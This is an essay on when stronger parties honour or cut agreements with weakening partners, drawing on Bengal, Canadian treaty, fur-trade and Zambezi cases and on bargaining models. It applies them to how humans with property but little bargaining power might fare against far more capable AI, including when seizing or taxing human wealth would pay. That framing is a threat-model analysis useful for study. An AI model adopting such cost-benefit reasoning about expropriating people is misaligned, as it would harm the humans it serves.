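# When Powerful Parties Keep or Break Agreements with Weakening Partners: Historical Cases and Their Bearing on Humans and Advanced AI

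## What the cases compare and why AI researchers cite them

Treaties, pensions, loans and land settlements often outlast the balance of power that produced them. If one side later grows much stronger, it has to decide whether to keep honouring terms it would refuse in a new negotiation. Historians mostly study such cases one at a time, in fields like colonial history or public debt. Some writers on artificial intelligence now compare them to learn what could happen to human property if machines surpassed people at nearly all work.

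The English East India Company's dealings with the nawabs of Bengal are a compact example. The nawabs governed Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, nominally on behalf of the Mughal emperor. In 1757 the Company, a trading corporation with its own troops, helped the army commander Mir Jafar overthrow the nawab and take his place. In 1765 the emperor gave the Company the right to collect the three provinces' revenue, and the Company agreed to pay Mir Jafar's son and successor a fixed sum each year for his household and retinue. By 1772 the payment had fallen by 70 per cent. The figures below come from Aitchison's *A Collection of Treaties, Engagements, and Sunnuds*, an official compilation whose revised edition appeared in 1876.

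| Year | Nawab | Yearly stipend (rupees) | Share of the 1765 sum | How the change came about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1765 | Najm ud-Daula | 5,386,131 | 100% | Agreement after the emperor's grant |
| 1766 | Saif ud-Daula, aged sixteen | 4,186,131 | 78% | New treaty on his accession |
| 1770 | Mubarak ud-Daula, a child | 3,181,991 | 59% | New treaty on his accession |
| 1772 | Mubarak ud-Daula | 1,600,000 | 30% | Order of the Company's directors in England |

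In July 1871, a speaker in the House of Commons put the original stipend at £530,000 a year and the next one at £410,000, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates.

The 1765 agreement closes with the nawab's hope that it would be "inviolably observed, as long as the English Company's factories continue in Bengal". The text appears in *Indian Records* (1870), an anonymous compilation supporting a later nawab who was pressing his family's claims in London. The Government of India answered those claims in a letter of the same year, preserved in the British Library's *Abstract of Letters from India 1870*. Its officials held that every treaty had been a personal arrangement with one nawab, not a lasting promise. Their evidence was that each successor had received terms "changed for the worse", and they noted that the nawab "was too weak to resist the changes which the Company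 made". On the next page, they added that conquest, "however effected", ends treaties between conqueror and conquered.

Many other weakened parties did better than this, and some did far worse. The question is when repeated dealing protected a weaker side's property after its bargaining power had fallen. Several of these terms need to be defined before the cases can help answer it.

"Stronger party" and "weaker party" here refer to the two sides after power has shifted, regardless of which was stronger when they made the agreement. In the 1680s the Mughal emperor Aurangzeb could order the English out of his dominions, and his officers seized the East India Company's trading posts, but a century later the Company was the stronger party.

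Bargaining power is what a party can obtain because the other side needs that party or fears a quarrel with it. It differs from rank and wealth. Mir Jafar had much of it in 1757, when the East India Company could hardly have replaced a hostile ruler without him. His descendants kept the title and a large income long after the Company had stopped needing anything from them.

Repeated dealing is a relationship in which each side expects to meet the other again, so how it behaves today affects how it is treated tomorrow. A merchant who cheats a regular supplier loses next year's deliveries, and that loss may outweigh what he gained by cheating. Such a relationship protects the weaker party only while the stronger one still gains enough from future dealings to make restraint worthwhile. In Bengal, the Company and the nawabs dealt with each other for over a century, but by 1772 the Company collected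 the revenue and commanded the troops itself.

Breach means taking or withholding what an agreement promised, without the other side's free consent. Forced renegotiation means replacing an agreement with a worse one under pressure, so that no single act looks like a breach. Both happened in Bengal. The Company obtained a new treaty in 1766 and another in 1770, and it had a plausible case for the 1766 cut. It had already taken over the defence of the provinces, and according to the texts in *Indian Records* the whole reduction fell on the nawab's guards and attendants, whose allowance dropped from 3,607,277 rupees to 2,407,277, while the household's 1,778,854 stayed the same. But the nawab who agreed to this was sixteen, and under the treaty of 1765 he could not dismiss his own chief minister without the approval of the Company's council. The next nawab was younger still. The directors ordered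 the cut of 1772 without a new treaty and, as officials acknowledged in 1870, "during his minority". It remained in force long after he came of age. Mubarak ud-Daula died in 1793, and Aitchison gives 1.6 million rupees as the rate still current in 1876.

Redress is later compensation, return of property or legal recognition for a past breach, and it can take a very long time. In 1850 the Anishinaabe peoples of Lake Huron and Lake Superior ceded their territories to the British Crown in the two Robinson Treaties. In return they received, among other things, a perpetual yearly payment worth about $1.70 a head on the Huron side and $1.60 on the Superior side, which the Crown promised to increase if the land yielded enough to do so without loss. The Crown raised the payment to $4 a head in 1875 and never raised it again. By the time of the Supreme Court of Canada's *Ontario (Attorney General)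 v. Restoule* (2024), neither Canada nor Ontario disputed that they had long been in breach. The Court required an increase reaching back to 1875 because refusing one would be "patently dishonourable", a phrase that the National Magazine's *Restoring the honour of the Crown after a breach of treaties* quotes from Justice Jamal's reasons. It directed the Crown to negotiate the amount with the Superior communities. The Huron communities had already settled for $10 billion, according to Murton Stoehr's *Supreme Court of Canada declares Canada a ‘Historically dishonourable treaty partner’*.

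Stronger parties have also admitted a wrong but refused to redress it. *Indian Records* quotes Sir William Denison, acting governor-general of India in 1864, who thought that the British had treated India's former rulers "most nefariously". He still decided to leave inherited injustices alone, asking "where could I stop?" if he compensated one family's children.

### What a weaker party can keep or lose

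"What happened to the weaker side" can refer to its members' lives, their property (including payments that others owe them), their political power or their share of total wealth. People often treat these as the same thing, but in these cases they repeatedly had different outcomes. By 1876 the nawab's family had kept their lives, their title and 30 per cent of the original pension, but they had lost their political power, and a special Act of 1873 had declared the nawab legally incapable of taking on debts.

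Share of total wealth is the easiest of the four to overlook, since a group can lose most of it without anyone taking anything. Suppose a group owns a tenth of an economy, and its holdings grow by 2 per cent a year while the economy grows by 5 per cent. After fifty years the group is about 2.7 times as rich, but its share has dropped from 10 per cent to a little over 2. Whether that is a loss depends on what the group wants. It can buy more of most goods than before, but it is less able to compete for things in fixed supply, such as land, and if wealth buys influence, it will have less influence too. The Robinson payments are a harsher version, because the Anishinaabe had bargained for a payment that could rise with the yield of the land. The Crown froze the sum, so even people who were paid in full and on time fell behind what the Crown had promised.

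The subject comes up in discussions of AI because of this gap between keeping property and keeping power. Advanced AI, meaning systems far more capable than humans at nearly all tasks, does not exist as of late 2026. If it did, human labour might lose most of its market value, and people would have to live on what they own. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan describes such a world, in which AIs do all the work and humans draw an income from land and companies. Humans would then have a great deal of property and very little bargaining power, roughly the nawab's position in 1772. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi thinks that AIs with property of their own would leave human property alone, because each would fear being next. He supports this with cases from British India and the American South, and names Tasmania as the likeliest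 exception, where taking everything may have been profitable for the colonists. Filan doubts that the fear of being next would protect people who produce nothing. Assadi notes that some Indian royal houses kept their lands until 1948, but a sceptic can point to the nawab's stipend.

### Four questions for every case

Cases as seemingly different as a pension, a bank loan and a land treaty can be compared by asking what the stronger party promised, how power shifted, what the stronger party then delivered, and what, if anything, held it to its promise.

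It is hard to establish what a treaty promised because the answer depends on who reads it and how. The officials of 1870 thought it "idle to dwell on the particular phrases" of the Bengal treaties and judged them by the parties' relative position, meaning which had turned out stronger. Canadian courts do nearly the opposite with old treaties with Indigenous peoples. They read the words generously, look for the intention the two sides shared at the time, and settle doubts in favour of the Indigenous signatories. Much of *Restoule* depended on one phrase, under which the amount "paid to each individual" would not exceed £1 a year (about $4 then) or such further sum as the Queen might order. The Supreme Court of Canada read this as a soft cap. The Crown must raise the payment up to $4 when the land's revenue allows it. Beyond $4 the Crown has discretion, but it must exercise that discretion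 honourably, and judges can review its decisions.

The order of events matters most when assessing the shift in power, because weakness can have caused a breach only if it came first. The Government of India dated the nawab's loss of real power to between 1772 and 1781, but the stipend had begun to fall in 1766. He lost money and power together, and each loss probably contributed to the other, since a nawab with less to spend on armed men was easier to overrule the next time.

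What the stronger party delivered should be compared with what its promise would amount to today, since a payment of four dollars per person was worth much less in 2024 than in 1875.

The last thing to compare is why the stronger party complied, and here the evidence is usually thinnest. A government may keep paying because a breach would lose it useful cooperation, because others would stop trusting it, because a rival power or a court would intervene, because its officials feel bound, or because the amount is too small to be worth a quarrel. The nawab's 1.6 million rupees is a puzzle, because in 1870 the Government denied that his family had any claim or "acquired rights" whatever, yet it went on paying. Habit and the low price of avoiding a scandal seem the most likely explanations, but that is a guess. When we don't know why a party complied, its compliance is poor evidence for any particular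 theory of why promises last.

### How the cases reach us

There is no complete list of agreements whose parties later became unequal, and the well-known ones are not a random sample. Some of the resulting bias makes weaker parties seem to have fared better than they did. Groups that were destroyed leave fewer records and file no claims. The Superior and Huron Anishinaabe went to court in 2001 and 2014 because they had survived as organised communities with chiefs, members and lawyers, so the examples of redress to descendants include only groups that survived. Groups that never obtained an agreement are also missing. According to Assadi, the colonists in Tasmania found no authorities to negotiate with. If he is right, there was no treaty to break, and a study of treaties would leave out one of the worst outcomes on record.

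Other distortions run the opposite way. Famous breaches attract more study than compliance, since a pension that arrives every year leads to no lawsuit or parliamentary debate. Aitchison gives a few sentences to the four treaties and cuts of 1765 to 1772, and half a sentence to the hundred years of payment that followed. There is no good way to tell whether the two kinds of distortion are similar in size.

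The documents also come from people with a stake in the outcome. Aitchison compiled his volumes for official use and gives no reason for the cut of 1772. *Indian Records* was written on the nawab's behalf and blames the greed of the Company's servants, helped by the child's stepmother. The two sources give the same stipends for 1765, 1766 and 1770, which is reassuring, but at least one of them, and perhaps both, can't be trusted on motives.

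Many of the best-documented cases have the same stronger party. Britain or the British Crown was on one side in Bengal, in the Robinson Treaties and in New Zealand, with the same legal traditions and sometimes the same precedents, so these cases are not independent. A tally of promises kept and broken would therefore be weak evidence of how often stronger parties keep their word. Comparisons within a single case are safer because the parties stay the same while one circumstance changes, as when the East India Company found that it could cut the Nawab of Bengal's stipend without a new treaty.

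## When breaking an agreement pays more than keeping it

The East India Company began cutting the nawab of Bengal's stipend about a year after agreeing to it. A short calculation shows why a party that cares only about its own gain might honour an agreement for years and then stop, without any change in its character. The calculation leaves out the scruples, habits and internal quarrels that real governments and companies also have, so it measures only how much protection the stronger party's self-interest gives a weaker one.

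### Seizing now or a year later

Suppose the weaker party owns something that the stronger party could take. Taking it would bring an immediate gain, the seizable value S, and a one-time cost, C, which covers soldiers, lawyers and any penalty from an outside protector, meaning a third power that would punish a breach by force or by law. While the agreement holds, the stronger party gains v a year from the weaker party's cooperation, in trade, taxes or military help. It gains another r a year, the value of its third-party reputation, from others who would stop dealing with it after a breach. The discount factor, δ, is how much a gain next year counts today. If δ is 0.95, a gain of 100 next year is worth 95 now.

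Seizing today brings S − C. Waiting a year and seizing then brings v + r + δ(S − C). Waiting is better if

v + r + δ(S − C) > S − C,

which rearranges to

v + r > (1 − δ)(S − C).

The right-hand side is what the stronger party loses by getting the property a year late, similar to a year's interest on its value. If v only falls and nothing else changes, the stronger party does best to breach in the first year the condition fails, because it will fail in every later year too.

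In the examples below, v is 20 in year 0 and falls by 10 per cent a year, and δ is 0.95.

| S | r | C | v must exceed | Year of breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 14 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| 100 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 22 |
| 100 | 5 or more | 0 | no minimum | never |
| 100 | 0 | 60 | 2 | 22 |

In the first row, v is still just high enough in year 13, at 5.08, but too low in year 14, at 4.58. Doubling the property halves the time its owner can keep it. The numbers are invented, and nobody could measure v or S this precisely for a real treaty, but the direction of each effect doesn't depend on them. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) derives a condition of the same form for an AI that can either tax people or rob them.

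The stronger party should compare seizing the property now with seizing it later, since the property will still be there next year. In year 4, all future dealings together are worth about 90, less than the 100 from seizing, so a party that had to choose once and for all would seize then. But seen from year 4, collecting v for ten more years and seizing in year 14 is worth about 131, so the stronger party behaves well for another decade even though it already values the property above the relationship. An observer in year 10 could not tell it apart from a party that will never breach, so early compliance is weak evidence about what comes later. Something similar holds between states. Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that in the standard models a rising state has every reason to keep the peace while its power grows.

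Patience protects agreements less than people often assume, and how much it helps depends on what there is to take. A chest of gold worth 100 can be spent only once. If δ rises from 0.95 to 0.99, v has to exceed only 1 for the agreement to hold, and the breach doesn't come until year 29. Land that yields 5 a year is worth 100 at a δ of 0.95 and 500 at 0.99, because a more patient party values future income more. So (1 − δ)S is 5 in both cases, and the breach comes in year 14 however patient the stronger party is. If breaking the agreement also has a one-time cost of 60, patience brings the breach forward from year 22 to year 15, because a more patient party weighs that cost against many more years of income. A stipend is like land, since whoever stops paying it saves the money every year.

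The "never" in the table also holds only if others stay away for good after a breach and their business doesn't shrink in the meantime. If they return after ten years, losing 5 a year until then is equivalent to a one-time loss of about 40, and the breach comes in year 19.

### When the weaker side sees the date coming

The weaker party can make the same calculation, and it will act before year 14. It might move its wealth out of reach, arm itself, or stop improving what it expects to lose. Each of these changes the stronger party's calculation.

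If there is a one-in-ten chance each year that the weaker party will leave with everything it owns, waiting becomes riskier for the stronger party. In the first example, v must then exceed 14.5 instead of 5 for the stronger party to keep the agreement, and the breach comes in year 4. In the extreme case, the weaker party knows the date of the breach for certain and can move everything overnight, so it would leave in year 13. The stronger party, expecting this, would seize the property at the start of year 13, so the weaker party would leave in year 12, and so on back to year 0, when one year's dealings bring in 20 and the property is worth 100. In practice flight is expensive and nobody knows the date, which is probably why agreements over movable wealth last. A weaker party whose wealth is land has more time before a breach, but can't take the land away to avoid one.

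Arming works better the earlier it starts. Suppose the weaker party can raise C from 0 to 60, but the increase takes effect only the following year. Until year 4, the stronger party does better to tolerate this, because many good years of dealings remain. From year 5, it does better to seize at once, before the defences are ready. The weaker party will probably feel the need for protection most strongly after that point, when trying to get it could prompt the stronger party to seize.

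The effect on investment is less dramatic but begins immediately. An improvement that costs 10 and brings in 1 a year from next year onwards is worth 19 to an owner who expects to keep it for ever. To an owner who expects to lose it in year 14, it is worth about 9 in year 0 and less each year after that, so this owner never makes it. Neglected property also tempts the stronger party less, so it isn't clear whether the breach comes earlier or later, but there is less wealth altogether.

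Both sides could gain if the stronger party promised in year 0 not to seize anything in year 14. But in year 14 the stronger party will have no reason to keep that promise, and both sides know this in advance. This is the commitment problem, in which a party that expects to grow stronger can't make a believable promise to keep today's terms.

The best-known version of the argument is about war. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) describes two states that divide something of value every year, with no court above them. One of them is rising. Its chance of winning a war is p₁ this year and p₂ from next year on. Once it has risen, it will demand as much as it can get without making the other side fight. The declining state, whose cost of war is c, therefore does better to fight now if

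δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

Suppose the prize is worth 1 a year and δ is 0.95, so the whole future is worth 20. The rising state's chance of winning a war goes from 50 to 70 per cent, and a war costs the declining state 2. If the declining state fights now, it can expect half of 20, less 2, which is 8. If it accepts peace, the most it can hope for is the entire prize this year and a fifth of it every year after, which is worth 4.8. So it fights, although both states would prefer a permanent split that gave it 45 per cent of the prize. That share would be worth 9 to it, and the other 55 per cent would be worth more to the rising state than a war. In Fearon's words, the declining state "fears the peace it will have to accept". This can happen even if it doesn't expect an attack and neither side is mistaken about the other.

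Fearon applies this problem to 1914. German leaders worried about the growth of Russian power, and Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but such a deal would have been "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". He thinks the problem made Berlin more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself. He also describes a partial remedy, in which a rising state gives away some of the sources of its new strength, as when European powers that gained territory allowed their rivals to gain some too. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) applies the problem to AI, with humans as the declining side that stops the process early.

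A more general condition comes from Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*. Let B be the value of everything the two sides will ever divide, and let M₁(t) and M₂(t) be what the rising and the declining side could each secure by fighting in year t. Bargaining breaks down if

δM₁(t + 1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

The left side is roughly how much the rising side's power grows in a year, and the right side is how much fighting would destroy. The speed of the shift therefore matters as well as its size. If a war destroys a fifth of what is at stake, two patient states will fight over the shift only if the rising side's chance of winning jumps by more than 25 percentage points in a single step. Most declines are slower than that, so a party that weakens a little every year may never reach a year in which resistance is worthwhile.

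### Worse terms instead of seizure

A slow decline is likely to produce a series of agreements, each worse for the declining side. Powell describes a later model by Fearon in which states bargain over territory and each concession makes the next demand harder to resist. If power shifts smoothly with territory, the states never fight. The rising side makes one demand after another, and each leaves the other side just indifferent between accepting and going to war. War becomes possible when one concession changes the balance abruptly, for instance by handing over a mountain pass. The Finns may have had a similar concern in 1939, when Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland. On Fearon's account, they refused largely because they expected him to use the gain to press for more.

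Thomas and Worrall (1988), in *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts*, study a firm and a worker who agree on a wage but can each walk away whenever the market offers something better. The worker dislikes risk and the firm doesn't mind it, so the ideal wage would never change. But no court enforces the agreement, and a constant wage may leave one side better off quitting. Each state of the market has a range of wages at which both sides will stay. The best contract they can sustain keeps the wage constant while it is within the current range and otherwise changes it just enough to bring it back.

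*Limited Commitment Models of the Labor Market* (2007), a later survey by the same economists, gives the reasoning. If the wage is about to fall although the firm isn't tempted to leave, the firm could pay slightly less this year and slightly more next year. The worker would be just as happy and the total cost would be lower, so the original contract was not the best available. In the best contract, wages fall only when the firm would otherwise quit and rise only when the worker would.

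In the first example, this turns a breach into a forced renegotiation. Suppose the 20 that the stronger party gains in year 0 is what remains after it pays the weaker party a stipend of 10. As before, the remainder shrinks by 10 per cent a year if the stipend stays the same. In year 14 the remainder falls below 5, which gives the stronger party a reason to seize the property. Cutting the stipend from 10 to 9.58 brings the remainder back to 5 and removes that reason. By year 20 the stipend is 7.43, and by year 30 it is 5.85. The weaker party keeps its property by accepting a smaller income. This works as long as its cooperation is worth at least 5 a year to the stronger party before any stipend. Below that, even cutting the stipend to zero won't prevent a seizure.

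A few bad years can leave the weaker party with lower pay for good, because cuts of this kind don't reverse themselves. If its stipend has fallen to 7 and it then recovers a little, so that the stronger party would pay up to 9 again, the stipend stays at 7 because 7 is still within the range. It rises only if the weaker party finds a better alternative elsewhere.

Reputation gives little protection here. In the table, an r of 5 was enough to prevent seizure for ever, but only because others would see the seizure and react to it. If the weaker party signs a new treaty, outsiders may not see a breach, and the stronger party keeps both its r and the savings. This may be why the Company made new treaties for its first two cuts in Bengal.

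The two theories differ on how far the cuts go. Thomas and Worrall describe the best contract that both sides could sustain, in which the stronger party takes no more than it needs to stay. In Fearon's model, it takes everything it can without provoking a fight. Which is more accurate probably depends on who sets the terms. The Company's cuts in Bengal look more like Fearon's model. They were deep, and the first two came when a boy succeeded to the title, when the Company was not obviously about to leave. But neither theory explains why the cuts then stopped.

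### What patience can support

The folk theorems, a group of results in game theory, seem at first to offer the weaker party more hope. James Friedman proved one in 1971 for games that players repeat for ever. If the players are patient enough, any outcome that is better for each of them than an equilibrium of the game played once is stable, because anyone who departs from it can expect the others to fall back on the worse equilibrium from then on. In 1986 Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin extended this to nearly every outcome that leaves each player better off than the worst the others could force on it.

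These theorems show that cooperation is possible without a court, but not that it will happen, because many other outcomes are also stable, including very unequal ones. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) found that in employment, too, many different contracts can enforce themselves once there is some surplus to share, and that they differ in how the firm and the worker divide it.

The smallest share a weaker party can be made to accept is the important quantity for it, and this share falls as the party weakens. Powell's war payoffs can be used to calculate it. Suppose again that fighting destroys a fifth of the prize. Neither side will then accept a share smaller than four fifths of its chance of winning. If both sides are patient enough, they can sustain any division that gives each at least that much.

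| Stronger party's chance of winning a war | Least the weaker party can be held to | Most it can keep |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 60% |
| 60% | 32% | 52% |
| 70% | 24% | 44% |
| 80% | 16% | 36% |
| 95% | 4% | 24% |

If a treaty promises the weaker party 40 per cent and the stronger party's chance of winning is 70 per cent, honouring the treaty is stable, but so is cutting the share to 25 per cent. The theory allows either outcome, and which one occurs may depend on what both sides have come to expect. Custom, law and the wording of the old treaty could matter a great deal at this stage, because each side can use them to predict what the other will treat as a violation. Once the stronger party's chance of winning passes 75 per cent, no amount of patience or trust in the relationship can sustain the treaty.

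The theorems also assume that the players repeat the same game for ever, whereas a weakening party plays a worse game every year. Kocherlakota (1993), in *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment*, shows why this matters. Two people have incomes that vary by chance but always add up to the same total, and neither can be forced to share. Whoever is rich today gives to the other because "any rich agent is sure to be poor again sometime in the future" and will then want help. In his example, each has an equal chance every year of getting everything or nothing, and they can't sustain equal sharing if they value next year at half as much as this year. By the same arithmetic, they can if they value next year at about 0.59 or more of this year. He also proves a folk theorem that any steady division both prefer to going it alone is stable if they are patient enough.

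If one of the two parties becomes permanently rich, it no longer has a reason to give, however patient it is, because it will never need help in return. Models of support for old people avoid this problem by including a younger generation that repays the givers, which is impossible with only two parties.

All these results rely on the threat that the injured side will respond later, so that side has to still be able to. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers who would each prefer a quiet life to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repetition doesn't help them, however long they expect to be neighbours, because the one who is betrayed may be dead. Weaker parties are sometimes in this position. A people that loses its land may also lose the organisation it would need to retaliate, refuse to trade or warn others. A stronger party that knows this has less to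 fear from seizing all the land than from seizing part of it.

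## Trading companies and partners who were useful for a time

A partner who can't retaliate, and has no court or ally to do it for him, is protected only by what the stronger party still expects to gain from him. Distant suppliers who traded with European companies were often close to this position. Some companies kept careful accounts, so historians can see when this protection held and what it was worth in goods.

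### Furs at York Factory

In 1670 the English Crown gave the Hudson's Bay Company a charter to trade for furs around Hudson Bay, in what is now northern Canada. Its largest post, York Factory, served nearly a million square kilometres of land controlled by Cree, Assiniboine and Ojibwa peoples. They trapped the beaver, brought the pelts to the coast and helped feed the Company's men with fish and fowl. *Agents of their Own Desires* (Carlos and Lewis, 2001) describes a market in which neither side could force the other to trade. In 1714 the Company's directors in London told the governor of York Factory not to sell Brazilian tobacco to his own employees unless it was too damaged for the Indigenous traders to buy.

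The Company kept its accounts in made beaver, a unit equal to the price of one prime beaver skin. On its official list, a blanket cost 7 made beaver, a gallon of brandy cost 4, and three marten pelts were worth 1. Post managers usually charged more than the list price and called the difference the overplus. They also gave presents before trading began, because the Cree and their neighbours expected an exchange to open with a ceremony.

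In the 1730 accounts, for example, traders brought furs worth 47,656 made beaver at list prices and bought goods worth 31,834, which left an overplus of 15,822. They also received 1,900 in presents, for a total of 33,734, or 71 per cent of the list value of their furs. Carlos and Lewis use this percentage as an index of fur prices. The list was only a yardstick, so the figure doesn't mean that the Company cheated anyone of the other 29 per cent.

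These figures also show why the Company had little reason to rob its suppliers. Taking the furs of 1730 without payment would have brought in 47,656 made beaver once. Buying them left a margin of 13,922, before wages and shipping, and the Company could expect a similar margin the next year. With a discount factor of 0.95, a yearly margin of about 2,400 would have been enough to make trade worth more than robbery under the condition in the last section.

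However, the Company passed on almost none of the rise in London beaver prices. In their survey of the fur trade, Carlos and Lewis put the price index at Fort Albany, a post further south, close to 70 from 1713 to 1731. By their figures, the average London price of a pelt rose about 40 per cent, from about 5.3 shillings between 1713 and 1722 to about 7.4 between 1723 and 1731. The Company did put some effort into improving the quality of its goods, which the index does not measure.

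In 1732 the Fort Albany index jumped to 81. Carlos and Lewis attribute this to higher European prices and to the arrival of la Vérendrye, a French trader pushing west into the Company's hinterland. The London price that year was 7.12 shillings, slightly below the average of the previous nine years, so French competition probably mattered more. The York Factory index jumped in 1738, the year la Vérendrye set up a post in that fort's hinterland. By the early 1750s it had reached 115, about two thirds above its old level, and the London price had risen by roughly as much. Competition seems to have made the Company share a gain it had earlier kept for itself.

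The traders could also refuse a bad price. Carlos and Lewis estimate that at least 75 to 80 per cent of the traders' labour still went into hunting, gathering and other work outside the fur trade, so a year without the Company's goods caused hardship but not famine.

Higher prices meant that the Company's suppliers were earning more from beaver than ever, but over time they also led to the depletion of the animals that made the suppliers valuable to the Company. York Factory received an average of 34,300 beaver pelts a year from 1740 to 1743, but 18,000 in the 1750s and 15,500 in the 1760s. Carlos and Lewis estimate from a population model that the number of beaver fell to about half the level that would have supported the largest sustainable catch. Local custom made restraint difficult. Outsiders could not trap on another group's land for trade, but they could kill beaver there for food,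 so a hunter who spared animals one year couldn't count on finding them the next.

### A single buyer after 1821

France left the fur trade when Britain took over New France in 1763, but Montreal merchants soon replaced the French and formed the North West Company. Cree and other traders played it off against the Hudson's Bay Company. According to the Dictionary of Canadian Biography, both companies offered high prices and handed out large amounts of liquor, but they also intimidated Indigenous people and at times seized each other's furs by force.

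In 1821 the rivals merged as the Hudson's Bay Company, which was the only large buyer until the late 1840s. The company closed some of its posts, gave its suppliers a narrower choice of goods and "drove a harder bargain", according to the historian Theodore Binnema, quoted in Daily Kos' *Indians 101*. Its new governor, George Simpson, wrote in 1822 that Indigenous people had to be kept in a "proper state of subordination" and made dependent on the Company. The Encyclopedia of Saskatchewan's *Simpson, George (1787-1860)* reports that he wanted to refuse credit and ammunition to anyone who did not show that they were working harder.

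Some of these changes would have made sense even if the Company had not wanted to take advantage of its suppliers. After the merger it did not need two posts near each other, and Simpson also cut his own workforce sharply, according to the Encyclopedia of the Great Plains. The anthropologist Oscar Lewis, also quoted by Daily Kos, thought the merger was good for the Blackfoot because it minimized liquor sales and steadied the trade. From 1835 the Company offered vaccination against smallpox. No price index exists for these years like the one Carlos and Lewis built for the eighteenth century, so the size of the suppliers' loss is unknown.

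Still, the Company fairly clearly behaved more like Fearon's rising state. It was not about to leave, so under Thomas and Worrall's best contract its terms would not have changed.

Credit strengthened the Company's hold on trappers. According to eCampusOntario's *Economies prior to the late 20th Century*, the Company paid for furs in credit at the post, so trappers had to spend their earnings where they sold their pelts. It started paying cash only in the late nineteenth century, when the railway was bringing rival buyers closer. In *Commerce by a Frozen Sea*, Carlos and Lewis conclude that Indigenous people in the eighteenth-century trade lived better than most workers in Europe, but later fell behind.

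In 1870 the Company's territory passed to Canada, which paid the Company for it and made separate treaties with many of the peoples who lived there. The stronger party was now a government that wanted land for settlers and valued skill in trapping beaver much less than a fur company had.

### Payment before delivery

Credit worked in the suppliers' favour in a part of Africa where buyers could rob them far more easily. *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007) studies villages around the upper Zambezi and Kasai rivers in the second half of the nineteenth century. Caravans, typically of 70 or 80 people, came from the direction of the Angolan coast to buy ivory, rubber and beeswax. They controlled the supply of guns and could leave before anyone organised a pursuit. Villages could not protect themselves by refusing to deal with a violent caravan, because it could rob them again.

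Villagers who gathered a large stock to sell invited an attack, but if they gathered only what they needed, caravans had no reason to come and both sides lost the trade. The villagers solved this by keeping little in store and making the caravan pay first. The caravan handed over cloth, tobacco and alcohol, which the villagers soon used up, and then waited months or even years while they gathered the goods they owed. A caravan that attacked during the wait would have found almost nothing to take.

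Some invented numbers illustrate the argument. Suppose a caravan can earn 60 by staying at home, 100 by trading, 150 by robbing a full village and 30 by robbing a nearly empty one. Because the caravan pays in advance, the 100 arrives later and is worth 100δ today, where δ is again the discount factor. If the villages are nearly empty, trade is the best choice for any caravan whose δ is above 0.6, and the others stay at home. The villagers deliver because the caravan would otherwise come back and take whatever they had. One traveller recorded a trader who seized ten men and ten goats from a chief who couldn't pay.

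The bargain needs only one return visit, not a long relationship. It also gave the lender a reason to protect his debtors, since a debtor who was robbed might not be able to repay him.

Villages were vulnerable when they had property they couldn't hide. If a village's cattle made robbing it worth 80, only caravans with a δ above 0.8 would trade, and the rest would attack. Leeson argues that such villages demanded tribute before trading. A caravan with a δ of 0.9 would value the trade at 90, which is 10 more than robbery, so it would pay up to 10 for permission. Tribute from patient caravans helped cover the losses caused by impatient ones.

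Caravans seeking slaves were the worst case, because they wanted the people themselves. Leeson finds few mentions of credit in the first half of the century and many in the second, when ivory, rubber and wax were replacing slaves, and he takes this as support for his explanation. The timing fits, but his evidence comes from about twenty European travellers, and the later ones may have taken more interest in how the trade worked. Thompson applies the model to a far stronger AI that must pay in advance for things humans haven't yet made.

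Leeson concedes that a caravan without competitors could have left villagers barely better off than they would have been without trade, so advance payment can stop robbery without securing a good price. Trappers on Hudson Bay after 1821 were in a similar position, since they also dealt on credit but had nobody else to sell to.

### The emperor and the nawab

The Mughal emperor Shah Alam II made the opposite kind of bargain, giving the East India Company what it wanted at the start and relying on it to pay him later.

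The Company had once been the weaker side. After Aurangzeb's officers seized its posts in the 1680s, it had to ask for pardon and pay a fine before it could trade normally again. But in October 1764 its army defeated the combined forces of the emperor, Shah Alam, and the nawabs of Bengal and Awadh at Buxar. The Royal Collection Trust recounts that Shah Alam then lived in exile at Allahabad. On 12 August 1765 he granted the Company the revenues of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa in return for a yearly payment, which Bhattacharya (2024), in *Yesterdate*, puts at 2.6 million rupees. The Company also let him have the districts of Kora and Allahabad.

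In 1771 the emperor left for Delhi under the protection of the Maratha confederacy, the Company's main rival in northern India. Warren Hastings, who became governor of Bengal the next year, declared that the Company would pay no more tribute, arguing that the emperor had become a tool of others. He sent troops to occupy the two districts, and in 1773 the Company sold them to the nawab of Awadh for 5 million rupees, a little less than two years' tribute. The British refused a new demand for the tribute in 1785, according to *The Fall of the Moghul Empire of Hindustan*.

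Hastings had a reasonable point about the money, which might well have ended up paying for Maratha armies. But the Company did not offer to give back the provinces. His accusers in Parliament later said he had first held that the emperor's grants counted for nothing because the British ruled Bengal by the sword, and then that the Company's lawful authority came from those same grants. If they were right, the grants were still useful to the Company after the payments stopped, and the emperor could no longer take them back.

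The nawab of Bengal was useful in a similar way. In 1765 the Company preferred to keep the old form of government, with the nawab at its head, rather than govern the provinces openly, according to *Najam-ud-Daulla*, a page on a local history site of Murshidabad, the nawabs' capital. On 29 April 1766 Robert Clive, the Company's governor, sat beside the young nawab at the yearly revenue ceremony. The nawab died of a fever nine days later.

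The Company needed someone to hold the title of nawab, but this nawab's brother could do so just as well, and so could the child who followed him. That may be why the Company could cut the stipend in 1766 and again in 1770, while the old form of government was still in place. A fur trader who disliked the prices offered could stay at home, and an African villager could leave the rubber in the forest, but a boy whom the Company had put on the throne had nothing comparable to withhold.

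The nawab's title then lost most of its value in 1772, when Hastings abolished the "dual government", in which the Company took the revenue while the nawab's officials ran the administration. *British India*, a volume of the *Cambridge History of India*, lists this among his early reforms. The same year, the directors halved what was left of the nawab's stipend.

### Nutmeg and cloves

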